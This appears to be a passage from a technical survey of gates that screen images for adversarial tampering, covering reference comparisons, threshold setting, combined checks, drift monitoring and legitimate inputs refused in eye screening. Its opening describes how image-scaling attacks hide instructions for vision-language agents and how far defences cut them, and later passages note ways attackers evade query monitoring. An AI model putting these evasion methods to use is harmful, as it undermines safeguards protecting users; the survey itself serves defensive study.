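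The testers first identified a system's scaling algorithm by giving it checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges, each of which produces artefacts that reveal the algorithm. They then hid the text in a dark part of a picture. They slightly changed the pixels that most influenced the shrunken image, so that shrinking turned the background red while the letters stayed black.

Decamouflage's published tests do not cover a few words hidden in a dark corner, because every hidden picture in them filled the frame. Such text is closer to the small-area attacks that earlier methods missed. *Chameleon* (2025) reports high success rates for hidden instructions and suggests that developers investigate checking whether an image's meaning stays the same at several sizes.

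Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested such a check, called ScaleGuard, in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. It cut the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% and refused none of the matching clean images. Against attacks adapted to the defence in a single round, it cut the success rate from 42.5% to 15.0%. In both cases, more than a third of the attacks that would have succeeded without ScaleGuard still succeeded, which is a high proportion for an assistant that can send email.

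Trail of Bits advises developers to limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking images. If they must shrink an image, they should show the user the version that the model receives. The company considers it a stronger defense to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This protects the user even when a gate misses the attack.

### A denoised copy, compared by learned features

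Comparing an input with a rescaled copy works against scaling attacks because the copy shows a different picture. An ordinary adversarial example contains no second picture, so the natural choice is to compare it with a denoised copy. But a pixel comparison then measures noise, whatever its source. If the denoiser removed an 8-level disturbance perfectly, a patch of cloth would have an SSIM of 0.93 with its denoised copy, whether the disturbance came from an attacker or a dim room.

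Learned features can avoid this problem, because a network can be trained to respond to some disturbances more than others. *Securing Visually-Aware Recommender Systems* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses learned features to protect online shops that recommend products partly based on their photographs. An attacker can change these recommendations by slightly altering the photographs.

The system first passes each photograph x through a denoising network T. A second network f, built on ResNet50, turns both the photograph and its denoised copy into lists of features. The gate then computes the distance between the two lists and refuses the photograph if the distance is too large:

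s(x) = ‖f(x) − f(T(x))‖, refuse if s(x) > 0.2

Training uses four versions of each photograph: a clean one, an attacked one, and a denoised copy of each of those two. It moves the features of the clean photograph and both denoised copies closer together, and moves those of the attacked photograph away from the other three. Yin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.2 by looking at the distances for clean and attacked photographs.

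The detector was trained on FGSM attacks of strength 16 and tested at strengths from 8 to 64. On one set of Amazon fashion products, it classified between 95.2% and 96.7% of photographs correctly. On a second set, of men's products, accuracy was 88.3% at strength 8 and between 94.1% and 96.6% at the higher strengths. A rival method, which had to be adapted from image classification, did worse in seven of the eight tests.

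These figures combine both kinds of error. About half the test photographs were attacked, so an accuracy of 88.3% means that the false rejection and false acceptance rates add up to about 23%. The false rejection rate could be anywhere from zero to 23%, so a shop with 100,000 unaltered photographs could wrongly reject none of them or about 23,000. The attacks also targeted only the recommender, but an attacker could try to fool the detector's network as well.

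This kind of reference suits an operator who has many examples of the expected attacks and can run two extra networks. Like the detectors trained on noise statistics, it may work less well on attacks that differ from its training examples.

### A plain white image

The reference does not have to resemble the input. In *Machine Beats Machine*, Rožanec, Papamartzivanos and colleagues (2022) compared every input with a plain white image. They had 1,194 photographs of a decorative shaver part from a Philips factory in the Netherlands, some altered with PGD, and wanted to separate the altered ones from the rest.

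A white image has the same value, 255, at every pixel. Its mean is 255, its standard deviation is zero, and its covariance with any other image is zero, because a constant cannot vary together with anything. Substituting these values into the SSIM formula gives:

SSIM(x, white) = (510μ + C₁) / (μ² + 255² + C₁) · C₂ / (σ² + C₂)

The score then depends only on the input's mean μ and variance σ². The first fraction measures how bright the window is, and the second measures how much its pixels vary. The arrangement of the pixels has no effect, so despite its name the score doesn't compare structure and acts as a noise gate with a brightness term.

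The table shows the score for a bright patch with a mean of 200, before and after independent noise.

| Patch | No noise | 2 levels of noise | 8 levels of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly flat (variance 4) | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Cloth (variance 400) | 0.124 | 0.123 | 0.109 |

The stronger noise lowers the score sharply on a smooth surface but barely changes it on cloth. Lighting also affects the score. If the flat patch dimmed from 200 to 150 with no other change, its score would fall to 0.82, a larger drop than 2 levels of noise would cause. The method therefore suits smooth, uniform products under constant light, as on a production line. It also has an advantage there over other references, because the part doesn't have to line up with anything.

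Rožanec and colleagues grouped the scores with DBSCAN instead of setting a threshold. DBSCAN is a clustering algorithm that joins points with enough close neighbours and marks isolated points as noise. It found two groups, one of clean photographs and one of attacked ones, and misplaced at most one photograph. It did this without labels, which would be useful against a new attack.

But clustering does not identify which group contains the attacks, and it needs a collection that already includes a fair number of them. With the settings used here, a group could form only around a photograph with at least ten photographs in its neighbourhood, so the first few attacks would at best be labelled as noise. To decide on single inputs as they arrive, an operator would have to turn the gap between the groups into a threshold.

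Rožanec and colleagues say that people could see the difference between the clean and attacked photographs in the experiment, and they leave open whether the method would work on fainter attacks. They also report that logistic regression, a standard classifier, barely separated the two kinds using the same SSIM scores. This is strange, because if a single score separates two groups, logistic regression should find the boundary easily. One of the two results is probably wrong, so until someone repeats the test, the formula is a better guide to what this gate can do.

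### Typical examples of each class

Another option is to compare the input with prototypes, which are stored examples of the class it seems to belong to. Comparing pixels works only if members of the class look almost identical. Photographs of two different dogs have no more structure in common, pixel by pixel, than the wolf and the sheep, so one dog might score 0.07 against another. Pixel comparison is better suited to a machine part that always lies in the same position.

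For more varied classes, the comparison has to use features. Soares, Angelov and Suri, in *Similarity-based Deep Neural Network to Detect Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks*, took them from VGG16. Their system, Sim-DNN, picks several prototypes for each class from the training images, at points where many similar images cluster. The similarity between an input's features x and a prototype π is:

S = 1 / (1 + ‖x − π‖² / σ²)

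Here σ measures how widely the images are spread around the prototype. The similarity is 1 for an exact match and 0.5 at a distance of σ. The system divides the similarity to the nearest prototype by the sum of the similarities to all the prototypes, and keeps a running average of this ratio. It flags an input whose ratio is more than a chosen number of standard deviations below that average.

Sim-DNN scored 89.9% on clean images and between 66.1% and 81.1% on attacked ones. It detected larger changes more easily, and its score on PGD attacks rose from 66.1% at a strength of 0.01 to 70.8% at 0.04.

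These results are hard to judge because Soares and colleagues define the score as the share of all decisions that were correct and give no separate false rejection rate. They also compare this score with those of ordinary networks, several of which scored 0% under PGD. Those networks had no detector, so they had to classify attacked images, which is harder than refusing them.

The design has two weaknesses. Because it divides by the sum, an input's value stays the same if its similarity to every prototype falls tenfold, though such an input should be highly suspicious. An attack may also move the features towards a prototype of the wrong class, so that an attacked image of a dog could score well against the ostrich prototype.

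Prototypes make a refusal easy to explain because the operator can show the rejected image beside its nearest prototype. The operator can also add or remove prototypes without retraining the rest of the system. These advantages may matter more to a quality inspector than slightly better detection.

### A second recording of the same scene

If the camera can take two pictures in quick succession, each can act as the reference for the other. This works well for damage that arises inside the camera and varies from one picture to the next. *A Simulation Framework for Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) studies one such case, in which an attacker aims radio waves at the cable between the sensor and the processor.

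The cable acts as an antenna, and the waves corrupt some of the data passing through it. The sensor sends its image one row at a time. When a row arrives damaged, the processor discards it and moves the next row up into its place. Each pixel records only one colour, in a pattern that alternates from row to row. The shift therefore makes the processor read green values as red or blue ones. The colours stay wrong until another lost row realigns the pattern, which leaves a purple strip across the picture. In simulations with randomly placed strips, the accuracy of ResNet50 fell from 71% to 49%.

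Zhang and colleagues displayed 100 photographs on a monitor and recorded each one twice without interference and again with it. The average SSIM was about 0.9 between two undisturbed raw images and about 0.5 between an undisturbed and a disturbed one. After the processor converted the raw data into ordinary colour images, the undisturbed pairs averaged 0.87.

A threshold of about 0.7 looks promising, but nobody has tested it here. Zhang and colleagues measured these values to check how realistic their simulated attacks were, and the values are averages, which do not show how many individual pairs would fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The camera was also fixed and filmed a still picture on the monitor. In a moving scene, undisturbed frames would differ too, and a shift of a pixel or two can lower SSIM as much as the interference did. The method suits a fixed camera watching a slow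 or still scene, and would be a poor choice for the aircraft approaching a runway.

Comparing two recordings also doesn't help detect faint digital changes. The attacked ImageNet photographs that Clements and Lao measured had an average SSIM of at least 0.958 with their originals. Two unaltered recordings of the same picture are less similar than that, so a gate that accepts the second recording would also accept the attack.

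A low score also does not show which of the two pictures is damaged. The system can take a third picture and keep the two that agree, but this does not work if the interference continues. Zhang and colleagues mention a more direct defence from earlier work, which changes the transmission protocol so that the receiver detects damaged packets. No detection rate is available for this defence, but a designer who can change the hardware should consider it first, because it would not depend on what is in the picture.

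### Earlier queries

With the references described so far, low similarity is the warning sign. When the gate compares an input with earlier queries, the danger is a score that is too high. An attacker who cannot see the classifier's weights often has to build an adversarial example by trial and error, submitting many slightly different versions of one image and watching how the answer changes. The rule becomes:

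refuse x if the highest SSIM between x and any stored query is at least t

In *Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024), Echeberria-Barrio, Gil-Lerchundi and colleagues tested a check of this kind on a classifier that looks for breast cancer in tissue images. For each query, the system stores the user, the image and the answer. It also records the distance to the closest earlier image, how many earlier images were closer than a threshold, and how many times the class probability had fallen. A run of near-copies with a steadily falling probability suggests that someone is searching for a weakness.

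The check detected 99.5% of attempts to build an adversarial example. It detected none of the examples made beforehand, because a single image with no near-copies in the query history looks like any other query. An attacker can therefore evade the check by building the example on another classifier and submitting it once.

This limit matters more because the test attacks were FGSM, BIM and PGD, which need the classifier's gradients. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradients on a private copy without querying the operator's system. The 99.5% figure therefore applies when the attacker develops the attack by querying the guarded system, as someone without the weights may have to.

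Echeberria-Barrio and colleagues name MSE, PSNR, SSIM and a related measure, FSIM, as ways to compare images, but do not specify which one they used or give a false alarm rate. The classifier's accuracy on clean test images stayed at 85.1%, but separate test images may not include the near-duplicates that honest users send. For example, a doctor may submit the same slide twice, or two neighbouring areas of one sample.

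When the paper's system suspects an attack, it returns the opposite of the model's answer so that the attacker believes the search has succeeded and stops. If a doctor had only resubmitted a slide, this would turn a correct cancer diagnosis into a false negative. The paper also suggests blocking the query or passing it to a second model, and either would be safer in this case.

Storing and searching the history takes resources too. Decamouflage needed 137 milliseconds for one SSIM check. At that speed, comparing an input with 10,000 earlier images would take about 23 minutes. A practical system would have to store a short summary of each image, or search only the latest queries from the same user. Searching only those queries takes fewer resources, but an attacker with several accounts could divide the queries among them.

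## Setting the threshold and combining several checks

The usual way to set a threshold is to decide what share of legitimate inputs the operator can afford to lose, then find the score that only this share exceeds:

1. Collect inputs from the cameras and conditions in which the gate will work, and remove any damaged or altered ones.
2. Compute their scores with the same code and settings that the gate will use.
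3. Choose a false rejection rate, such as 1%.
4. Sort the scores and put the threshold where about 1% of them lie above it.
5. Apply the threshold to a fresh set of clean inputs and count the refusals.

If low scores are suspicious, as with SSIM against a rescaled copy, the threshold goes at the low end of the list. The classifier's training images are a poor choice for setting the threshold of a volatility gate because the classifier has already fitted them. Its output tends to be more stable on them than on new images, so the threshold would be too strict.

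### Why the threshold should not depend on known attacks

A designer with examples of attacks could instead put the threshold where it best separates them from clean inputs. The threshold then depends on which attacks the designer collected. Suppose clean scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and attack scores follow a curve of the same width with a higher mean. If the collected attacks average 5, the best threshold is 4, and the gate refuses 16% of clean inputs. If they average 9, the best threshold is 6, and the gate refuses only 0.1% of clean inputs but would miss 84% of attacks that average 5.

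A threshold set for 1% false rejections is 5.3 in both cases. It still misses 63% of the weaker attacks, but the operator knows in advance what share of legitimate inputs it will refuse. Attack examples remain useful for comparing scores and measuring false acceptances. Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, point out that a representative set of outliers can be hard to obtain beforehand. It is even harder to obtain one for attacks not yet invented.

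The clean set must contain no attacked images. If nine attacked images slip into a set of 1,000 and get the nine highest scores, a threshold meant to refuse 1% of inputs will sit at the highest genuine score and refuse about 0.1%. Any attack that scores lower will pass. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports the same effect in experiments, where contamination often pushed the false alarm rate well below the target and substantially reduced detection.

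### A threshold with a guarantee

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version of this procedure with a proven limit on false rejections. Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn any score into a decision with a known error rate, without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve or any other shape. With n clean scores sorted from lowest to highest and a target rate α, the threshold is the score at position:

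r = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For 1,000 scores and a 1% target, 1,001 × 0.99 = 990.99, so the gate rejects any input with a score above the 991st lowest.

If a new clean input comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when ranked with the 1,000 old scores. The gate refuses the input if its score is in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/1,001, or just under 1%. A 1% target needs at least 99 clean scores. With fewer, even a threshold at the highest score could refuse more than 1% of new clean inputs.

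The guarantee limits only how many clean inputs the gate refuses, so it doesn't ensure that the gate catches attacks. If the score were a random number, the gate would still refuse about 1% of clean inputs but would catch only 1% of attacks. Angelopoulos and Bates tried the method on online comments with a target of flagging at most 10% of the non-toxic ones, and it flagged 70% of the toxic ones.

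The guarantee also holds only on average over all the clean sets the designer could have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that a designer with an unlucky set may get too many false alarms as long as that set is in use. With 1,000 clean scores and a 1% target, the long-run false rejection rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.6% in 90% of cases, and above 1% in 46% of cases. A designer who needs more certainty can reject only inputs that score above the 995th lowest clean score, which lowers the average rate to 0.6% and gives a 93% chance that the long-run rate is at most 1%.

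The same variation affects the check on fresh data. Among 1,000 new clean inputs, 3 to 20 refusals are consistent with a correctly set threshold. Thirty refusals would be a sign of a mistake in the code or a difference between the two sets of inputs.

### When new inputs stop resembling the old ones

The counting argument fails if new clean inputs differ from those used to set the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of images collected in the morning for a system used in the afternoon. A new lens, a software update that increases image compression, or a change of season can have the same effect. Consecutive video frames are also a problem because a thousand nearly identical frames contain little more information than one, so a threshold set on them may fit only that scene.

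*SpecGuard* (2026) scores prompts to language models to look for hidden triggers, and treats low scores as suspicious. Clean prompts averaged about 0.83 on a set of maths problems but 0.68 on requests for summaries. The score still separated both from prompts with a trigger, which averaged far less, but a threshold chosen for the maths problems could refuse many harmless requests for summaries.

If the operator can tell which group an input belongs to, such as which camera took it, each group can have its own threshold. Each group then needs its own clean scores, at least 99 for a 1% target. If only the mix of inputs changes and the operator knows the new mix, they can correct the threshold without new data by weighting the existing scores to match it.

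### When refusing is cheaper than risking an error

A 1% target is a convention, and costs are a better basis for the choice. Chow's rule, from 1970, compares the cost of a refusal with the expected cost of a mistake. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it for a wrong answer that costs 1, a correct one that costs nothing, and a refusal that costs c. If the most probable class has probability p, accepting costs 1 − p on average, so the rule is:

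refuse if p ≤ 1 − c

Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and a manual check costs $5, so c is 0.05. The system should refuse unless the top class has a probability above 95%. Accepting at 90% would cost $10 on average, twice as much as the manual check, while accepting at 97% would cost $3. The penalty for refusing can also vary between inputs. An aircraft far from the runway can wait for another picture more safely than one about to land.

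The probabilities need to be accurate only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision because both are above 0.8. Even so, *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

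Attacks make this worse because they can leave the classifier highly confident in the wrong class. The $5 rule would have accepted many of Goodfellow and colleagues' digits for this reason. A designer can instead group test inputs by the gate's score and measure how often the classifier is wrong in each group. If it is wrong on 3% of inputs with scores from 1.0 to 1.2 and on 8% of those from 1.2 to 1.4, the threshold for c = 0.05 should be near 1.2. But these percentages depend on how many attacks the test set contains, and the operator rarely knows how many to expect.

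### What rare attacks do to the alarms

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. Its gate refuses 1% of clean inputs and catches 99% of attacks.

| Input | Number | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Clean | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 | 989,902 |

Fewer than one refusal in 100 is an attack, even though the gate correctly classifies 99% of attacks and 99% of ordinary inputs. If each refusal leads to a $5 manual check, the checks cost $50,490, or $510 for each attack caught. That is worth paying if an attack could crash a car, but not if it could only mislabel a holiday photograph. If a refusal only makes the camera take another picture, the 9,999 false alarms may hardly matter.

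For half the alarms to be real, the gate would have to refuse only about one clean input in 10,000 while catching 99% of attacks. Setting a conformal threshold for that false-alarm rate requires about 10,000 clean scores, and a threshold that high would usually let more attacks through.

The share of alarms that are false is the false discovery rate, once averaged over repeated use. Bates and colleagues show how to limit it when an operator examines many inputs together. Each input gets a p-value, which is the share of clean scores at least as suspicious as its own, with 1 added to both the count and the total. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all m inputs from lowest to highest. It flags the first k, where k is the largest number for which:

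p_k ≤ k · q / m

Here q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. With 1,000 clean scores, the lowest possible p-value is 1/1,001. For a million inputs and a q of 10%, the procedure would need nearly 10,000 inputs at that value before it could flag any. Only about 1,100 would reach it, even if all 100 attacks scored higher than every clean input in the set, so the procedure would flag nothing. The operator would need about 100,000 clean scores to find the attacks this way.

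### Combining checks

Different scores catch different attacks, so a designer may want several. The table shows what happens when each of three checks refuses 1% of clean inputs and catches 80% of attacks. The first two columns of results assume that the checks err independently.

| Rule for refusing | Attacks caught, independent checks | Clean inputs refused, independent checks | Clean inputs refused, shared weakness |
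|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 80% | 1% | 1% |
| Any of the three flags the input | 99.2% | 2.97% | 1.87% |
| At least two flag it | 89.6% | 0.03% | 0.79% |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | 0.0001% | 0.34% |

In the independent case, majority voting catches more attacks than one check alone and makes 33 times fewer false rejections. But checks do not make errors independently on unusual inputs. A dim, grainy photograph has a high noise estimate, its classification may change under slight smoothing, and it differs from its denoised copy, so all three checks may reject it for the same reason.

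The last column shows the effect, assuming that 1% of clean photographs are dim and that each check refuses 70% of those but only 0.3% of the rest. Each check still refuses 1% of clean inputs overall, but majority voting now refuses 0.79%, 26 times the figure for independent checks. Nearly all of the clean inputs it refuses are dim photographs.

Running a second check only on inputs the first one flagged saves computation, because most inputs skip it. In the million-input example, a second independent check with the same error rates would cut the false alarms from 9,999 to 100 and still confirm 98 of the 99 attacks. If both checks performed poorly on dim photographs, as in the table, about 4,900 false alarms would remain.

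If any one of three checks can reject an input, setting each to falsely reject 0.33% of clean inputs keeps the combined false rejection rate at or below about 1%, however the checks are related. This is usually stricter than necessary, because the checks often reject the same inputs. A more exact method replaces each score with its rank among clean scores, takes the most suspicious of the three ranks as the combined score, and sets one conformal threshold for it on a separate clean set. This threshold accounts for any overlap between the checks because it is set on the combined scores.

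### Many weak filters together

Dasgupta and Gupta (2022), in *Dual-filtering (DF) schemes for learning systems to prevent adversarial attacks*, built a system from many weak checks. Image filters check each input before the classifier runs, and an outlier detector then compares the input with known examples of the class the classifier chose.

For each filter, the system subtracts the filtered copy from the image and measures the brightness and signal-to-noise ratio of what is left. It sets the acceptable range from clean images:

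lower limit = minimum − σ/μ, upper limit = maximum + σ/μ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the clean measurements. This follows the principle of using clean data, but a single odd image can set the minimum or maximum. The margin is also arbitrary, because σ/μ has no units and its effect changes with the scale of the measurement. A percentile would avoid both problems.

Dasgupta and Gupta tested about 30 filters separately on MNIST digits, using 250 attacked digits for each of four attacks. Every filter caught between 50% and 75% of each attack. They give no false rejection rates for these tests, so a filter that caught 50% may have been no better than random guessing. The filters complemented each other. A Sobel filter, which picks out edges, caught 50% of FGSM images and 75% of BIM images, while a filter that imitates oil painting caught 75% of FGSM images and 50% of BIM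 images. Dasgupta and Gupta concluded that combining one filter from each family works better than combining several from the same family.

They searched for good combinations with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates found so far. It favoured combinations that were accurate, fast and varied. In the dissertation behind the study, *Robust filtering schemes for machine learning systems to defend Adversarial Attacks*, Gupta (2021) found that short sequences could match the accuracy of all the filters together in less time, while randomly chosen sequences rarely did well. They measured accuracy during the search on known attacks, so the chosen filters may work better against those attacks than against new ones.

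Dasgupta and Gupta gave several standard learning methods either the raw pixels or the measurements from 14 filters, using 30,000 clean digits and 10,000 altered by each of three attacks. The combined filter measurements separated clean digits from attacked ones almost perfectly.

| Learning method | Correct with raw pixels | Correct with 14 filters |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 97.0% | 99.9% |
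| Neural network | 81.6% | 99.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.4% | 99.8% |
| Logistic regression | 79.0% | 99.7% |

The improvement is large, but it does not measure the benefit of combining filters, because the baseline is raw pixels rather than the best single filter. The methods were also trained on examples of the same three attacks used to test them.

Results on photographs were weaker. In tests with 200 clean and 200 attacked images per class, the system detected 92% to 93% of FGSM attacks on four CIFAR-10 classes, but only 70% to 76% of JSMA attacks, which change a few influential pixels. On two ImageNet classes, it detected 62% and 63% of JSMA attacks. Yet the paper's final comparison with other methods lists 98% detection for both attacks on CIFAR-10. The class-by-class figures are a safer guide to how such a gate would perform on photographs. The system also varies its filters at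 random to confuse attackers, but a separate test is needed to show whether a combined gate withstands an informed attacker.

### Noticing that the inputs have changed

Once the gate is in use, the refusal rate is the simplest sign of drift, a gradual change in the inputs. If a system receives 10,000 inputs a day and refuses 1%, it should refuse about 100 a day, typically varying by about 10 by chance. A lasting rise means more attacks, more damaged inputs or a change in legitimate ones. A fall also matters, because a threshold that has become too lenient lets more attacks through.

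*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that daily tests for a change, run at the usual 5% level, will almost certainly raise false alarms within a year. The expected number is about 18. The paper proposes a test that limits the chance of raising any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

Zamzmi and colleagues, who work mainly at the US Food and Drug Administration, use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to detect small, lasting shifts in medical images. Applied to the daily refusal rate x, the upper sum is:

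S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x − μ₀ − k)

Here μ₀ is the normal rate, k is usually half the standard deviation of the daily rate, and an alarm is triggered when the sum S exceeds four standard deviations. With a normal rate of 1% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points, k is 0.05 points and the limit is 0.4 points. If the rate rises to 1.1% and stays there, the sum grows by 0.05 points a day on average and passes the limit after about nine days. A rule that triggers an alarm only when a single day's rate exceeds 1.3% would take 44 days on average. The printed rule for detecting falls in the rate needs correcting before use because it compares a sum that is never positive with a positive limit, so it can never trigger an alarm.

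The standard deviation should come from the system's own history, because real inputs vary more than they would by chance alone. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) studied alarms for coordinated attempts to copy a model through its answers. Thresholds set on early weeks, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%, raised false alarms in 12% of later weeks. Setting thresholds on whole past weeks worked better than setting them on shuffled users or queries, because shuffling destroys the trends and clusters in real traffic.

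Batch size also affects how often some drift measures raise false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not change. The population stability index, a common measure that compares histograms, usually signals drift above 0.2. It raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18 for each of the 14 features, so an alarm is nearly certain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised fewer than one false alarm in 30 days at every batch size. An operator could apply this test to all the gate's scores and notice a shift before the shift reached the threshold.

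### When to reset the threshold

An alarm shows that something has changed but does not identify the cause. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* advises hospitals to look for the cause before choosing a correction. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, monitored chest X-rays from an NHS trust and found that most outliers had image-quality problems that staff could fix. In such a case, the hospital should fix the imaging and keep the threshold, because resetting it would let bad images through the gate. In *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026), by contrast, many alerts came from genuine recordings that differed from the training data, which suggests that the system needs updating.

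The operator should examine a sample of refused inputs and a sample of accepted ones. Resetting the threshold is justified if the new inputs are genuine, the change will last, and the classifier still handles them well. If the classifier's accuracy has fallen, it needs retraining first, and a volatility gate will need a new threshold after retraining. After a planned change, such as a new camera, the operator should collect new scores on clean inputs before putting the gate back into use.

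When conditions change constantly, Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using only the most recent scores or giving older ones less weight. The window must still be long enough for the target. In one of their examples, each score counts 1% less than the one after it, so the weights never add up to more than 99, which is too small a total for a reliable 1% threshold.

Resetting the threshold automatically from accepted inputs is a mistake, because the gate has already refused the clean inputs with the highest scores. If each monthly reset refuses the top 1% of what the previous threshold accepted, the gate will refuse about 12% of clean inputs after a year. The new clean set has to include legitimate inputs that the gate refused, so someone must check a sample of the refusals by hand.

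## Legitimate inputs that the gate turns away

When a gate is set to refuse 1% of legitimate inputs, the refusals fall mostly on certain kinds of picture, and sometimes on certain people. Noise, volatility and structural similarity all measure how unusual an input is, so the gate is more likely to refuse inputs that are rare but genuine.

A noise gate set on well-lit pictures will reject a grainy photograph taken in a dim room, even if the object in it is easy to recognise. A volatility gate may reject a pickup truck with a hard cover over its bed because it lies close to the classifier's boundary between cars and trucks. A similarity gate that compares each input with a denoised copy may reject a noisy but otherwise smooth medical scan and accept an equally noisy photograph of a shirt, because noise lowers SSIM most where a picture varies least.

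### A fifth of the images in Thai clinics

Much of the field evidence on refusals comes from screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. The screening systems reject photographs for poor quality, not for suspected tampering, but a patient whose photograph is rejected for either reason leaves without a result.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were trying out a system from Google Health. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses normally sent retinal photographs to a specialist elsewhere and could wait up to ten weeks for a result. The new system could in principle give one in less than ten minutes.

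Google's AI for detecting diabetic blindness rejected more than a fifth of the images in real-life tests, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review) and *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* (Engadget). The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject anything below a set quality, but nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Lighting also varied between clinics, and blur or dark areas could hide parts of the eye needed for a diagnosis (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

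Patients whose images failed had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for anyone who could not take time off work or had no car. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a rejected image showed no disease, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. Each new attempt required another upload, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

An earlier accuracy test in Thailand, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, 2018), could not have predicted this, because all 25,326 images it analysed were gradable, meaning good enough for a diagnosis. A later study of 7,651 Thai patients, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, counted ungradable images as a reason for referral. But its referral rate of 31.5% also includes patients with disease or low visual acuity, so it does not show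 how many patients the quality check sent away.

### Refusal rates in newer studies

Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, tested two systems on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre. Staff photographed the patients' eyes without pupil-widening drops, and an ophthalmologist then examined every patient with drops to provide the reference diagnosis. One system, IDx-DR, rejected 438 patients (25.5%) because of image quality. Another 133 had too few photographs or none, so 1,145 got a result.

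IDx-DR detected 90.2% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy among those 1,145, and 52.7% among all 1,716. The lower figure counts every missing result as a missed case, which is harsh if the clinic examines those patients anyway, but it is a better measure of what the system can do alone.

Patients with more serious disease were also less likely to get a result. The published rates imply that 42% of patients with more than mild retinopathy (130 of 313) got no result, compared with 31% of the other patients (441 of 1,403).

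The second system, RetCAD, flagged only 120 patients (7.0%) for poor-quality photographs and still gave them a score. An ophthalmologist judged the photographs of 1,217 patients usable, not many more than IDx-DR did. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review of screening in practice, describes a study with a wider gap, in which the software rejected 36% of images and the ophthalmologist rejected 16%. Human graders also disagreed with each other in a Kenyan study, *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening by ophthalmic clinical officers*, in which three levels of grader found 89.4%, 80.5% and 82.8% of eye images gradable.

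Refusals can also be very rare. In *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), a system called EyeArt rejected 4 of 1,996 images, all four because of cataracts. The photographers used the same camera model that was used for nearly all of the German study, and they also worked without drops. The camera does not explain the difference, but the software, the patients and the photographers' skill all might.

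A low refusal rate may also mean that a gate is too lenient. In an Indian study, *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), human graders could not judge 50 of 686 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts. The software rejected only 4 of those 50.

Many accuracy studies omit refused images. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) cites a review that found about 31 such studies. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, a study from Liberia published in September 2026, also evaluated accuracy only among participants with gradable images.

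### Who gets refused

In *Retinograd-AI*, Naik, Al-Khuzaei and colleagues (2025) trained a quality gate for images of patients with inherited retinal diseases, using 2,445 images that experts had labelled gradable or ungradable. The gate agreed with the majority of three experts on 91% of 133 other images. They then ran it on 136,631 images from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

| Patients | Images accepted |
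|---|---|
| Aged 0–15 | 39.0% |
| Aged 15–30 | 66.2% |
| Aged 30–50 | 82.5% |
| Asian or Asian British | 67.7% |
| Black or Black British | 74.5% |
| White | 80.2% |
| Male | 77.1% |
| Female | 82.3% |
| Disease-causing variant in the gene RDH12 | 27.1% |
| Disease-causing variant in the gene PRPH2 | 93.1% |

These gaps may not be the result of errors by the gate. Young children are hard to photograph, and RDH12 disease starts early and damages the part of the retina that the images need to show. However, experts could grade 112 of the 133 test images, and the gate wrongly rejected eight of those, including two from patients with RDH12 variants. Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate for these patients, but they are a reason to collect more images from them.

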